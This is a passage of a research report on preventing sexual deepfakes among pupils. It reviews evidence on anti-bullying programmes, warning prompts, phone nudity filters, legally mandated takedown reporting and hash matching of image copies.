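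To convert the second figure into numbers of pupils, we need a starting rate. AIR's *Effective Interventions That Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration and Victimization* (2022) cites a national survey in which 15% of US students aged 12 to 18 had experienced cyberbullying. A standard formula turns g into an odds ratio:

odds ratio = e^(−0.13 × π/√3) ≈ 0.79

The odds of being cyberbullied then fall from 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 to about 0.139, which is a rate of 12.2%. In a school of 1,000 pupils, that would mean:

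| | Pupils cyberbullied | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 150 | – |
| Average effect | 122 | 28 fewer |
| Low end of the confidence interval | 139 | 11 fewer |
| High end of the confidence interval | 108 | 42 fewer |

Sparing 28 children is worthwhile, but more than four times as many would still be cyberbullied. The interval describes uncertainty about the average programme's effect, so the result in any one school could fall well outside it.

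Newer reviews are less consistent. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Whole-school Interventions* (2025) found that programmes involving the whole school reduced the odds of cyberbullying by 25%. *Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying* (Bezerra, Florêncio and colleagues, 2026) covered only programmes that try to change what onlookers do. For bullying in general, these programmes reduced the share of pupils who bullied others by a quarter. The result for cyberbullying, based on only two studies, was inconclusive. The risk ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.40, so the data fit anything from a 39% fall to a 40% rise.

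Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of bullying prevention-associated interventions among children and adolescents*, assessed 100 pooled estimates from 30 meta-analyses. They rated the strength of evidence as high for three and very low for 53. All the statistically significant effects were beneficial, but those of school-based programmes were small.

### Three programmes

KiVa, a whole-school programme that began in Finland, focuses on bystanders. *The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK* (Axford, Bjornstad and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first randomised trial covered more than 8,000 Finnish children aged 9 to 12 in 78 schools. In that trial, KiVa cut the odds of being bullied by 32% and of bullying others by 18%, and the benefit for victims extended to cyberbullying.

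The results of the KiVa anti-bullying programme have varied a lot between countries. *The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa)* (Bowes, Babu and colleagues, 2024) cites reductions in the odds of being bullied of 43% in the Netherlands and 51% in Italy, and no effect in an earlier Welsh trial. Its own randomised trial, in 118 UK primary schools, found a 13% reduction. The share of bullied pupils fell by 2.6 percentage points in the KiVa schools and 0.9 points in the others, a difference of about 17 pupils per 1,000. Pupils were no less likely to say they bullied others. The programme cost about £21 more per pupil than usual practice in its first year and £1.65 more in later years. The pupils in this trial were 7 to 11 years old, younger than almost all the known makers of sexual deepfakes.

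Media Heroes, a German classroom programme against cyberbullying, has a longer and a shorter version. Bezerra and colleagues report that an evaluation found that pupils cyberbullied others less in at least one analysis, depending on the version, but that the number of victims did not fall significantly. NoTrap!, an Italian programme, trains some pupils to work with their peers. Polanin and colleagues note that none of its three independent evaluations assigned pupils at random, so schools or classes that were already improving may account for some of its apparent effect.

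### What the programmes change

KiVa is based on the theory that children often bully to gain status, and that onlookers help them by laughing or doing nothing. If onlookers disapprove, bullying becomes a less effective way to gain status. The UK version has ten 90-minute lessons a year, with role-play, videos and group work that teach pupils to recognise bullying, sympathise with victims and support them safely. Posters and high-visibility vests for playground supervisors remind pupils that adults are watching. Two or three trained staff members deal with confirmed cases and meet the children again one or two weeks later.

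It is less clear which of these parts matter. In the UK trial, pupils' empathy towards victims rose slightly, which accounted for 22% of the programme's effect in an exploratory analysis. But the pupils became less confident that they could defend somebody. Bezerra and colleagues also found no clear increase in defending victims or asking an adult for help.

The results for online bystanders are a little more encouraging. AIR's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration* includes a separate analysis of nine studies. The programmes seemed to make pupils more likely to step in (g = 0.29), but the interval included zero (−0.03 to 0.61). Programmes that tried to arouse empathy did better.

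Bullying can fall even when few extra pupils openly defend the victim. Bezerra and colleagues suggest that the programmes may work more through norms (what pupils think others approve of) and quiet requests for help than through open defence. A boy whose friends stop laughing has less reason to continue bullying, even if nobody confronts him. This explanation is plausible, but their review did not test it.

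There is also little sign that the programmes make adults respond better. Teachers in the KiVa schools were no more confident about handling bullying than other teachers. Li and colleagues likewise report that school programmes did not significantly improve staff responses.

### Trials on sexual images

The trial closest to this subject concerns real sexual messages and pictures. Touloupis (2024), in *School prevention of non-consensual sexting among middle adolescents*, studied 280 Greek pupils with an average age of 15. Their teachers gave 131 of them eight hours of lessons over four weeks, including a video about classmates who spread pictures of a half-naked girl. The lessons also covered consent, gender stereotypes and sexual thoughts. The other 149 had no lessons.

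Pupils reported how often they had sent sexual material to make someone feel bad, received it, or forwarded other people's. Each score appears to run from 0 to 12.

| Average score | Before | Just after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending, with lessons | 1.49 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Sending, without lessons | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| Forwarding, with lessons | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Forwarding, without lessons | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.16 |

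These promising results may not reflect a change in behaviour, because the questions covered the past year. Pupils answered them in October and again in mid-December, so about ten of the twelve months were the same both times. A change in behaviour during November could hardly have lowered the scores that much. The lessons seem more likely to have changed what pupils were willing to admit or what they counted as harmful. The June follow-up is more informative, but it still covered several months before the lessons. Touloupis also doesn't describe how pupils were chosen for the lessons.

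A trial of a programme to stop pupils making sexual deepfakes would need far more pupils. Suppose 2% of pupils make a sexual deepfake of another pupil each year, and the programme reduces this by 15%, to 1.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 32,000 pupils in each group, and more if they assigned whole schools to the groups instead of individual pupils. In a school of 1,000, three fewer pupils would make an image each year. A company with millions of teenage users could run a large enough trial more easily, and could count attempts on its own product instead of asking pupils what they had done.

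### A single picture may not count as bullying

*Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* (Gaffney, Ttofi and Farrington, 2021) gives a common definition of bullying, which requires an intention to harm, repetition and an imbalance of power. A sexual deepfake can fall outside this definition because the maker may create and send it only once.

Trials of cyberbullying programmes can miss victims of a single incident. The UK KiVa trial asked pupils how often somebody had bullied them at school in the last couple of months, and counted only those who answered "2 or 3 times a month" or more as bullied. A girl who appeared in one fake nude could accurately answer "once or twice", and the main result would count her as not bullied. That result therefore can't show whether a programme prevents such pictures.

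The two problems still overlap somewhat. *Prevalence and Correlates of Sext-Sharing Among a Representative Sample of Youth*, a Dutch study, cites research that links bullying to forwarding other people's sexual pictures and finds an abuse of power in both. The link is probably closest for friends who forward a deepfake, because they respond to an audience much as onlookers in a playground do. It is probably weaker for a boy who tries a nudify app alone out of curiosity, because he has no audience yet.

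Most of the evidence also relies on what pupils report about themselves. After a year of learning that bullying is wrong, they may under-report it, or they may recognise and report more of it. The Finnish trial is somewhat reassuring because its effects were slightly stronger when pupils reported on their classmates.

Few studies show how long the benefits last. Fourteen of the 23 studies that Bezerra and colleagues reviewed had no follow-up, and none followed pupils for more than a year after the programme. In one of the reviewed studies, support groups for bullied pupils helped only in the short term. In Polanin and colleagues' analysis, the effect on being cyberbullied was −0.14 straight after the programmes and −0.11 later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Benefits can also grow if a school continues the programme. Bowes and colleagues cite a Dutch trial in which KiVa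 had larger effects after two years.

### Programmes that help less or backfire

School anti-bullying programmes may help teenagers less than younger children. Hensums, de Mooij and colleagues (2022), in *What Works for Whom in School-Based Anti-bullying Interventions?*, combined the individual answers of 39,793 pupils from ten studies. Among children under 12, the programmes cut the odds of bullying others by 29%. From age 12, the odds ratio was 1.01 (0.71 × 1.43), meaning no reduction. They suggest this is because adolescents care more about status and autonomy and are less willing to accept adults' authority.

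Programmes that encourage online bystanders to step in may be an exception, since Torgal and Espelage found that they worked better with older pupils. This gives a designer who can reach only teenagers a reason to focus on the people who receive a picture.

Some common measures may lead frequent bullies to bully more. Hensums and colleagues found that pupils who already regularly bullied others reported doing so more after programmes that included school assemblies or extra playground supervision. Public attention may have angered them or confirmed their reputation as powerful. They may also have become more aware of what counts as bullying and reported it more fully. The analysis was exploratory and drew on only ten of 36 eligible studies, many of them about KiVa, so it supports caution more than it supports abandoning assemblies.

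The pooled results also suggest that some programmes may do harm. The estimates from Polanin and colleagues imply that programmes' true effects on how much young people cyberbully others vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.24. If these effects are normally distributed, about a fifth of programmes increase cyberbullying. Differences in how the studies measured bullying could explain some of this variation. *What Works in Violence Prevention Among Young People?* describes an earlier review of 16 evaluations, five of which had mixed results that included harmful effects.

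### What can a product copy?

The messaging app is the best place to use what schools have learned about bystanders. In the composite incident, six friends received the picture and two sent it on. If any of them reports it, the app could stop further forwarding and hide the laughing reactions while someone checks the picture. The boy would then get less of the attention he may have wanted. This is untested, and he could still show people the picture in person.

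Products should also let bystanders help without confronting a friend. In the Snapchat conversation at Radnor, a boy who disagreed with hiding the videos from the girls' parents would probably have found it easier to report the videos secretly than to object in front of everyone. The app could promise not to reveal who reported them, though in a very small group the others may guess.

A product can also show users what their peers think. Most young people in Thorn's survey thought sexual deepfakes harm the person shown, so a boy who expects his friends to be impressed may be wrong about many of them. The product could show him this finding in a short message when he tries to upload or forward a picture. Experiments with on-screen prompts are a better test of that idea than school trials. The message should not include how many teenagers make such pictures, because that could make the behaviour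 seem normal.

The results on age and assemblies suggest that when an app refuses a request, it should do so privately and respectfully. A public notice that the app has blocked a boy for making nudes might embarrass him, but it might also impress his friends and would tell everyone that a picture exists. Similarly, a school assembly about nudify apps could advertise them to pupils who had never heard of them.

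A few seconds of on-screen content cannot replace 15 hours of lessons with a teacher who knows the class. Høgsdal, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a product on its own, reported in *The effects of an app to prevent negative outcomes of cyberbullying*. They randomly assigned 32 Norwegian schools to get a support app immediately or after the study. The main analysis, which included everyone who was offered the app, found no significant benefits. However, the app was designed to protect the mental health of young people who experienced cyberbullying, not to stop the bullies. With 586 pupils, the trial could also have missed a small effect.

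A product can't provide a teacher's continued attention. In the KiVa programme, school staff meet the children again to check that the bullying has stopped. A week or two after someone reports a picture, a messaging app could ask them whether it has come back, but someone at the school would still have to notice if a child stopped coming to lunch.

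## Do warnings and delays stop teenagers from making or forwarding images?

Warnings probably stop some teenagers, mainly those acting on impulse, but no published trial appears to have measured how many. In field experiments, a warning cut by about a third the share of men who entered a site that asked for sexual pictures of women, and about one in six prompts on Twitter stopped an offensive reply from being posted. Warnings are likely to be most useful against forwarding, but they are a poor substitute for a product that refuses to make sexual deepfakes.

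### How friction is meant to work

A boy who uploads a classmate's photo on a dare may be thinking about his friends and barely about her. A warning gives him a few seconds to reconsider. It can also explain the law or the harm to her, and once he has read it he can't claim he didn't know. Even dismissing it takes a little effort, and many tools don't require any. Fowler reports that one 17-year-old told Common Sense Media's researchers there were "no hurdles or anything you have to jump over".

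A warning or delay on its own still lets the user go ahead. Many trials of online warnings tested something stronger, because the site also withheld what the person was looking for. Those trials therefore don't show the effect of a warning alone.

### Trials in which people could carry on

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks. When someone in the treatment group was about to post a reply that software classified as offensive, Twitter showed them the text again and let them edit it, delete it or post it anyway. The control group saw no prompt. The researchers, who all worked for Twitter at the time, measured what people posted. They did not report users' ages.

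After seeing the prompt, users posted 69% of the replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. About a third of the revised replies were no longer offensive, so roughly one prompt in six kept an offensive reply off the site. Some users just replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks, and 3% of the sampled revisions were more offensive than the original.

Overall, prompted users sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, averaging 5.8 each instead of 6.2. That fall is much smaller than one in six because most offensive replies didn't trigger a prompt. Users wrote only about two replies each that qualified for one, partly because Twitter prompted nobody more than twice a day. The prompt also seems to have had some lasting effect, since 13% fewer prompted users went on to write a fifth qualifying reply.

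*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes an Australian experiment that came closer to image abuse. The researchers built a men's fitness website with an advertisement for a fake pornography site that offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. They randomly assigned the 528 people who clicked on the advertisement to three groups. One group went straight to the fake site. The other two first saw a full-screen warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, either as text alone or as text with a nine-second animation of a man being arrested.

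| | No warning | Text | Text and animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the advertisement | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Reached the fake site | 96 | 98 | 117 |
| Clicked "enter" | 61 (60%) | 76 (43%) | 94 (38%) |

The two warnings together reduced the share who clicked "enter" from 60% to 40%. They apparently worked best on people who were only mildly interested. Among those who reached the fake site, about 79% of those who had continued past a warning clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the unwarned group.

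The participants did not know they were being observed, so the trial measured real behaviour. But it measured whether they entered a site, not whether they uploaded a picture, and many may only have wanted free pornography. None of these trials tested a delay on its own. The animation came closest to testing a longer pause, but its advantage over plain text could easily be due to chance.

For legal and ethical reasons, Prichard and colleagues could not recruit minors. Most participants were probably men aged 18 to 32. The researchers think the findings also apply to 15- to 17-year-olds, who share images in similar ways and could easily understand the text. They acknowledge that adolescents in an earlier study rated a warning that "police may be called" as less effective than adults did. That study concerned legal pornography, where the threat was hard to believe, while their own warning only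 stated the law.

A legal warning at the right moment may help teenagers even if it contains nothing new to them. Thorn found that most teenagers already know the law, but few of the men can have been unaware that sexual images of children are illegal, and the warning still worked on them.

### Trials in which the site also refused

Since 2021, people in the UK who search Pornhub for terms associated with CSAM have seen a warning, and in 2022 the site added a chatbot that directs them to a counselling service. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues analysed about 2.2 million browsing sessions that triggered the warning and found that almost 82% triggered it only once.

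The 82% figure doesn't show how many people the warning stopped, because some would have searched only once anyway and the researchers had no data from before the warning began. Somebody who deleted their cookies and searched again would also have counted as a new session. Comparing searches with and without the chatbot is a little more informative. About 0.080% of searches triggered the warning in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, compared with 0.088% in July 2023, when it was switched off. But those months were a year apart, and the wording of the warning had changed in between. The number of people who went to other sites is unknown.

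Google has also changed the warning above the results of such searches. The old version focused on reporting illegal material, while the new one emphasises the consequences of searching for it and offers confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of sessions with further searches of this kind fell by 3.8 percentage points more than it would have under the old warning. Several of the researchers work for Google. The study compared only the two warnings, so it doesn't show how much either reduced searches compared with no warning.

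Only 0.73% of the new warnings led to a click on a link to help. If teenagers respond similarly, a product has to explain the harm in the short warning text that everyone sees, rather than behind a "learn more" button.

The largest test of wording took place on a search engine for the dark web, a part of the internet designed for anonymity. The search engine blocks searches for CSAM and shows a warning instead. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) tested eight messages against a neutral one. On the days when the site chose messages at random, all eight led more people to click on a self-help programme than the neutral one did. The most effective message told users that searching for and viewing CSAM adds to the harm to children.

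The new messages did not detectably change the number of banned searches. The odds that a search triggered a warning were 8% lower than before the campaign, but the data were consistent with anything from a 25% fall to a 13% rise. Better wording may therefore change what people do after seeing a warning without making them search less.

This trial may have come closest to including adolescents, because a separate survey found that a significant proportion of the people seeking CSAM on the search engine were under 18. But the site does not track individuals, so the researchers could not report separate results for minors.

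The trial also shows why companies shouldn't choose a warning just by asking people which one they prefer. In an earlier study, participants rated messages about personal control and distress as the best at encouraging people to seek help. On the real search engine, messages about distress did worst of the eight. *Internet Matters x Nominet research* (Reeves, 2023) describes panels of young people who judged campaign messages against sharing nudes. Such panels can identify wording that teenagers find ridiculous or confusing, but they can't show whether a message would stop anyone.

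Self-reports have a similar weakness. In Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026), three quarters of the people seeking CSAM who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The published summary combines these two very different outcomes.

### Warnings on children's phones

Apple's Communication Safety warns children before they view or send pictures that may contain nudity. It is on by default for under-18s, and its latest version also covers gore and violence, according to 9to5Mac (2026). Help Net Security's *Apple expands what parents can block, approve, and limit* reports that the feature also blurs nudity in Messages and FaceTime. Apple (2025) says child-appropriate defaults apply even if a parent postpones setting up the child's account. But an account with a false adult birthday may not get them.

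Google's messaging app has a similar feature called Sensitive Content Warnings, which blurs suspected nudity and interrupts users who try to send or forward it. Instagram does the same in direct messages. Both are on by default for teenagers. Like Apple's feature, they check pictures on the phone, so they can work in encrypted chats and on new pictures.

Meta has published some of the few figures on how people respond to these warnings. In July 2025, it said that users who saw Instagram's warning decided against forwarding a suspected nude about 45% of the time. It also said that more than 40% of the blurred images people received in June stayed blurred. These figures cover all ages, and without a comparison group they can't show how many people would have stopped anyway. Some may also have sent the picture through another app. Apple and Google do not appear to have published comparable figures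 for minors.

Companies designed these features mainly for children who receive an unwanted nude or are about to send one of themselves. A boy who is sending a fake nude of a classmate may dismiss a warning about the risks of sharing nudes of himself, because it seems irrelevant. The software can detect nudity but usually can't tell whose body it is or whether the image is real. Companies could cover both situations by using the warning to ask whether the person in the picture has agreed to have it shared, and to explain that consent matters for fake nudes too.

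The UK government wants to replace warnings with a block. The UK News' *UK government warns Big Tech over nude images sent by children* reports that in June 2026 the government gave Apple, Google and other companies three months to stop children from taking or accessing nude pictures on their devices. According to the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), the companies made some progress, but not enough, so the government is preparing legislation. The law would require phones to block nude images by default in every feature, including the camera and other companies' apps, until users proved they were adults. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, reports that child-safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn about scanning.

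The government is mainly concerned with grooming, exploitation and sexual blackmail, but the plan could also have a large effect on sexual deepfakes. If the block worked throughout the phone, a boy could not view a fake nude on it, whichever app or website made it. A single generator could not achieve this by refusing requests. He could still use a computer or an older friend's phone, and a nudity filter might let through a fake bikini picture.

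A block also makes the detector's mistakes more serious. If the software wrongly flags a photo of a rash that a girl wants to send to her doctor, she can dismiss a warning with one tap, but a block stops her from sending the photo. A phone that blocks nude images should at least let a child report a picture without opening it.

### Where in an incident would a warning help most?

In the composite incident, the generator could show a prompt when the boy uploads the photo, asking whether the girl in it had agreed to let him edit it. He could lie with one tap, but he would know he was lying. However, the prompt would have to appear for almost every photo of a person, and most of those edits are harmless.

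Before it generates a picture, the generator has the instruction as well as the photo, so it can question far fewer users. It could also hold a realistic edit of an apparent minor for ten minutes before showing it, which would give a boy egged on by his friends time to lose interest. Nobody appears to have tested this, and he might use the time to look for a faster tool. Nudify apps are unlikely to add such a delay voluntarily, because their operators earn money from quick results.

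The phone or messaging app can intervene before a boy first shares a picture, even if a nudify app made it. But by then he has already decided to make the picture, and may have made it to show his friends. A warning at this point also does nothing about teenagers who make pictures but don't share them.

**Before each forward.** The boy's friends are probably easier to persuade than he is, because they put no effort into the picture and some may feel uncomfortable about it. The effect of friction also accumulates with each round of forwarding. Suppose the boy sends the picture to six people, and two of every six recipients forward it to six new people each, for three rounds. Without any warning, 90 people receive it (6 + 12 + 24 + 48). The table shows the average number of recipients if a warning stops some people, either at the first share or at every forward.

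| Share of people who stop | Warning at first share only | Warning at every forward only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| One in six, as on Twitter | 75 | 60 |
| 45%, as Meta reported | 50 | 28 |

The pattern of sharing is invented, and the effect would be smaller in a school where pupils could get the picture from several friends. But if the boy heeds a warning at the first share, nobody receives the picture, an advantage the averages don't show. An app should therefore warn at both points.

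The check should look for nudity in the picture itself as well as for a label that marks a message as forwarded, because a screenshot sent as a new picture wouldn't carry the label. Neither approach helps much when pupils gather round one phone, although blurring the picture every time someone opens it would make showing it off more awkward.

These effects may be smaller among teenagers. A boy who is alone may stop when he sees a warning, but if his friends are watching, tapping past it could become part of the dare. Someone determined to make an image will probably continue in either case.

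### Warnings that wear off or give people ideas

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. On Twitter, users cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt, and the rate fell with each further prompt. The initial rate was about the same for people who repeatedly wrote offensive replies as for those who did so once, so even repeat offenders may respond to a warning they haven't seen before. Protect Children recommends changing the messages regularly. That should help, though a teenager who sees a new message every day may still stop reading them.

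Showing fewer warnings is probably a better solution. Twitter's prompt was well targeted, because people judged 95% of a sample of qualifying replies to be toxic. A warning on every uploaded photo of a person would almost always appear on harmless requests. Even on Grok, the Delft researchers confirmed abuse in only about 3% of the conversations they analysed. A teenager who has dismissed 50 warnings while adding hats to photos of his friends will probably dismiss the next one without reading it.

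A warning can also introduce teenagers to the feature it is meant to discourage. If an app tells every new user not to undress people in images, a 14-year-old who had never thought of it learns that the app may be able to. The notice should appear only when somebody tries, and it doesn't need to name the technique. It could ask "Has she agreed to this?", which wouldn't give anyone a new idea, though it would confuse a user if it appeared on a harmless picture by mistake.

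### Should a product slow abuse or refuse it?

A generator should refuse to make a sexual deepfake, however good its warnings are. If it shows a warning and then produces a sexual image of a 15-year-old, it has still produced CSAM. A warning may even lead users to think the decision is theirs.

The argument for slowing abuse rather than refusing requests is that a refusal may send people to a worse tool. Using the earlier invented figures, suppose that of 100 people who are refused, 40 make the image elsewhere, and each causes 1.5 times the harm. Suppose also that a warning persuades a third of makers to stop, roughly the effect in the Australian trial.

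| Response to 100 attempts | Made here | Made elsewhere | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Refusal without explanation | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Refusal with a warning | 0 | 27 | 40 |

If 60 of the refused makers succeeded elsewhere instead of 40, the remaining harm after an unexplained refusal would be 90, and the warning alone would look better. But this comparison overstates the warning's benefit, because it assumes that nobody who is warned goes elsewhere. It also ignores that the company would be knowingly making the pictures. If the company refused and put the warning on the refusal screen, it would not make the pictures, and the warning might reduce displacement too. A one-third reduction is probably optimistic, because better wording had small or undetectable effects on Google and the dark web search engine. But the screen has to display something, and adding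 a sentence about the harm to the girl takes almost no effort.

Warnings and delays are better suited to doubtful cases, such as the edit that makes a boy look very fat. In the earlier example, a filter that stopped 35 cases of bullying also blocked 995 friendly jokes. If users saw a question instead, and a third of the bullies stopped, it would prevent about 12 cases while most of the jokes went ahead. The question would still interrupt users more than 80 times for each case it prevented, so designers should reserve it for edits that are both realistic and unkind.

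## Does reporting get images removed, and does it help the child?

Reporting can remove a sexual deepfake from a public platform but not from a classmate's phone, and in most of the known school cases pupils shared the pictures privately. Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to act on a valid request within 48 hours, but no published audit appears to have measured how often they meet that deadline. Reporting would probably help the depicted child most if the pupils who receive the picture reported it early and the platform hid it while checking the report.

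### Noticing the picture and telling somebody

The girl in the composite incident couldn't report the picture until the third day, when a friend showed it to her. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that many of these pictures circulate in private groups and disappearing messages, which the people shown can't access. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) warn in *Mapping the Burden* that a victim's searches for a picture can make it more prominent in search results and recommendations.

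Many depicted children don't tell their parents. In Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), 34% of victims told a parent, while 62% of other young people expected that they would. With only 82 victims, the true share of victims who tell a parent could be from about 24% to 44%, which is still well below 62%. The two groups may differ in other ways, and people often predict their own behaviour badly. Either way, a product that relies on parents to start a report will miss many children.

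Children are more likely to use a platform's tools than to seek help offline. In Thorn's late 2025 survey, 87% of the minors who had had an online sexual interaction used online tools afterwards, while 46% sought offline support. Most of these interactions did not involve deepfakes. Since 2020, preteens have become more likely to use the tools and less likely to ask for help offline, and in 2025 more of them told nobody. For some children, the reporting screen may be the only place where they see advice.

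Many young people also doubt that their school can help. Children of the Digital Age's *Sexual Deepfakes in Schools and the Challenges of Reporting Abuse* (2026) describes a Brazilian survey of 679 people, mostly aged 16 to 21, in which 19% thought their school would know how to respond. The sample was not representative, but the doubt is understandable given how some schools handled the cases described earlier.

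### Finding the form and filling it in

Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the US deadline of 19 May 2026. It found a way to report a sexual deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. For five of the 16, it found no link that worked without an account, though two of those companies promised to provide one on deadline day.

A depicted child may need a way to report without an account because she is too young for one or has never used the app. Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven large platforms between February and May 2026 and found that each had at least one. But Google encouraged people to sign in for faster help, and Snapchat warned that leaving out a username might limit its investigation.

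The menus can also confuse a child who has never taken a nude picture. On deadline day, Indicator found no option for deepfakes in the Snapchat app, where pupils shared the pictures in several of the known school cases. The closest option was "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes". An option such as "Someone shared a sexual picture of me, real or fake" would be clearer. Snapchat also asked people to report both in the app and through a web form, which makes a frightened child report the same picture twice.

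According to National Law Review, a valid request under US law needs a physical or electronic signature, enough information to find the picture, and a short statement that the person pictured believes in good faith that it is non-consensual. It doesn't need an identity document, and someone else can file it on that person's behalf. Giving enough information to find the picture may be the hardest requirement, because a girl who isn't in the group chat where it was shared can't link to the message. A friend in the chat would have to help her.

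A form that also required a parent's signature would exclude some of the children who most need it. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 American adults about reporting intimate images of themselves. Some chose to report to a platform because they could do it without telling strict, religious parents.

### The 48-hour rule

Platforms covered by the Take It Down Act must meet the 48-hour deadline and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* says the rule probably covers messaging and gaming services as well as social media.

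The 48-hour deadline depends on a request from the person shown or somebody acting for them. If a boy in the group chat reports the picture without speaking to the girl, his report may not start the clock. The platform can and should still act on it, because he may see the picture days before she does.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule. FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number and send status updates. This would be an improvement, since none of the seven platforms that Harlan and colleagues examined gave a clear timeline or a way to ask follow-up questions. If a platform misses the deadline, the person can complain to the agency online (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The complaint site also accepts reports of platforms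 that have no removal process (FTC, 2026).

JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the agency threatened the sites' operators with legal action. The FTC's letter template treats such sites as covered platforms that must offer a removal process. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. A removal process would do little for a depicted child, because she rarely knows which site a classmate used, and he still has the picture on his phone. But the lack of one gives the agency a reason to act against operators who may be hard to reach in other ways. NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, reports the first seizures of web domains under the law in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*.

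These steps don't show how many images platforms remove on time. The Act doesn't require platforms to cover intimate images in their transparency reports, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on them to publish figures voluntarily. The most useful figures would be the number of valid requests, the share that led to removal within 48 hours, and the same figures for minors alone.

The rule covers only intimate pictures and videos. A cloned voice that confesses to theft, or a clip that makes a boy look ridiculous, falls under a platform's own rules on bullying or impersonation, and the Act sets no deadline for removing either.

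### Did platforms remove reported pictures before the rule?

On X in 2024, whether an image was removed depended entirely on which form people used to report it. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures of five invented women from ten new accounts. They reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations.

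| | Reported as nudity | Reported as copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures removed within 21 days | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | – | 20 hours |
| Accounts suspended | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, temporarily |

The researchers attribute the difference to the law. US copyright law required X to act on valid complaints, while the ban on non-consensual nudity was only X's own policy. The copyright reports also included an address, a link to the original picture and other details that may have made them easier to process. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although a true removal rate of up to about 11% could still easily have produced no removals in 25 independent reports.

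The audit gives some reason to expect that a legal deadline will help, but it doesn't show how X treats reports now. University of Michigan School of Information's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* gives October 2026 as the conference publication date, so the results may look more recent than they are. The audit also used pictures of adults, with hashtags that made them resemble the consensual pornography X allows. X might have responded differently to an image of an obvious 13-year-old.

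Copyright is a poor way for a child to get an image of themselves removed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Law of One’s Own* that copyright law is meant to protect copyright holders. The photographer usually owns the copyright, so a girl may have a claim over a selfie but not over her school portrait. X also gave the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the picture.

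Before the main audit, Li and colleagues tested whether reporting one copy of a picture led X to remove identical copies. X left the identical copies online, even when the same account had posted both. The Act now requires platforms to look for such copies.

### Waiting for an answer

Five of the 13 people whom Li and colleagues interviewed had been minors at the time of the abuse. Three could stop dealing with reports within about 12 hours, but the other two needed months. Some participants avoided looking for copies, so copies may have remained online even then.

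The most common complaint in the interviews was that platforms answered too late or not at all. One person submitted Google's removal form four to six times because websites kept re-uploading the pictures. The researchers recruited people who had at least started to report, and found many of them through victims' networks, so these 13 interviews can't show how often reporting fails. All of the interviews took place before the 48-hour rule applied.

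Participants also objected to platforms leaving a picture visible during the review. Harlan and colleagues found that TikTok and X hide a reported post only from the person who reported it. This may spare the girl from seeing it again, but her classmates can still look at it.

Hiding a picture as soon as somebody reports it prevents more views if the report comes early. The table shows the share of views that each response would prevent if half of all views came on the first day, half of the rest on the second day, and so on.

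| Time of the report | Platform hides it immediately | Platform removes it after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours after posting | 84% | 21% |
| 3 days after posting | 13% | 3% |

The pattern is invented, but Li and colleagues' audit cites research in which attention to online content peaked within 30 hours. If attention in a school fades at a similar rate and the girl reports the picture on day three, the platform could comply with the law and still prevent almost none of the views. A quick report from one of the boy's friends would prevent many more, if the platform hid the picture before finishing its review.

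Removing an image late is still worthwhile. Techdirt describes victims' fear that anyone who looks them up online will find the picture, which could affect their education, jobs and relationships. A 14-year-old girl may worry about this for years.

### How hash matching finds copies

Hash matching can extend one report to many copies. In a simplified version, software shrinks a picture to eight squares and measures each square's brightness. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the picture's average and 0 for the others.

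| Picture | Brightness of the squares | Average | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported fake | 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 90, 70, 50 | 110 | 11001000 |
| Slightly brighter copy | 210, 190, 70, 50, 200, 100, 80, 60 | 120 | 11001000 |
| New fake from another photo | 70, 190, 180, 50, 60, 200, 90, 40 | 110 | 01100100 |

The brighter copy has the same fingerprint as the reported picture, so the platform can block it. The new fake shows the same girl, but four of the eight digits in its fingerprint are different, about as many as for an unrelated picture.

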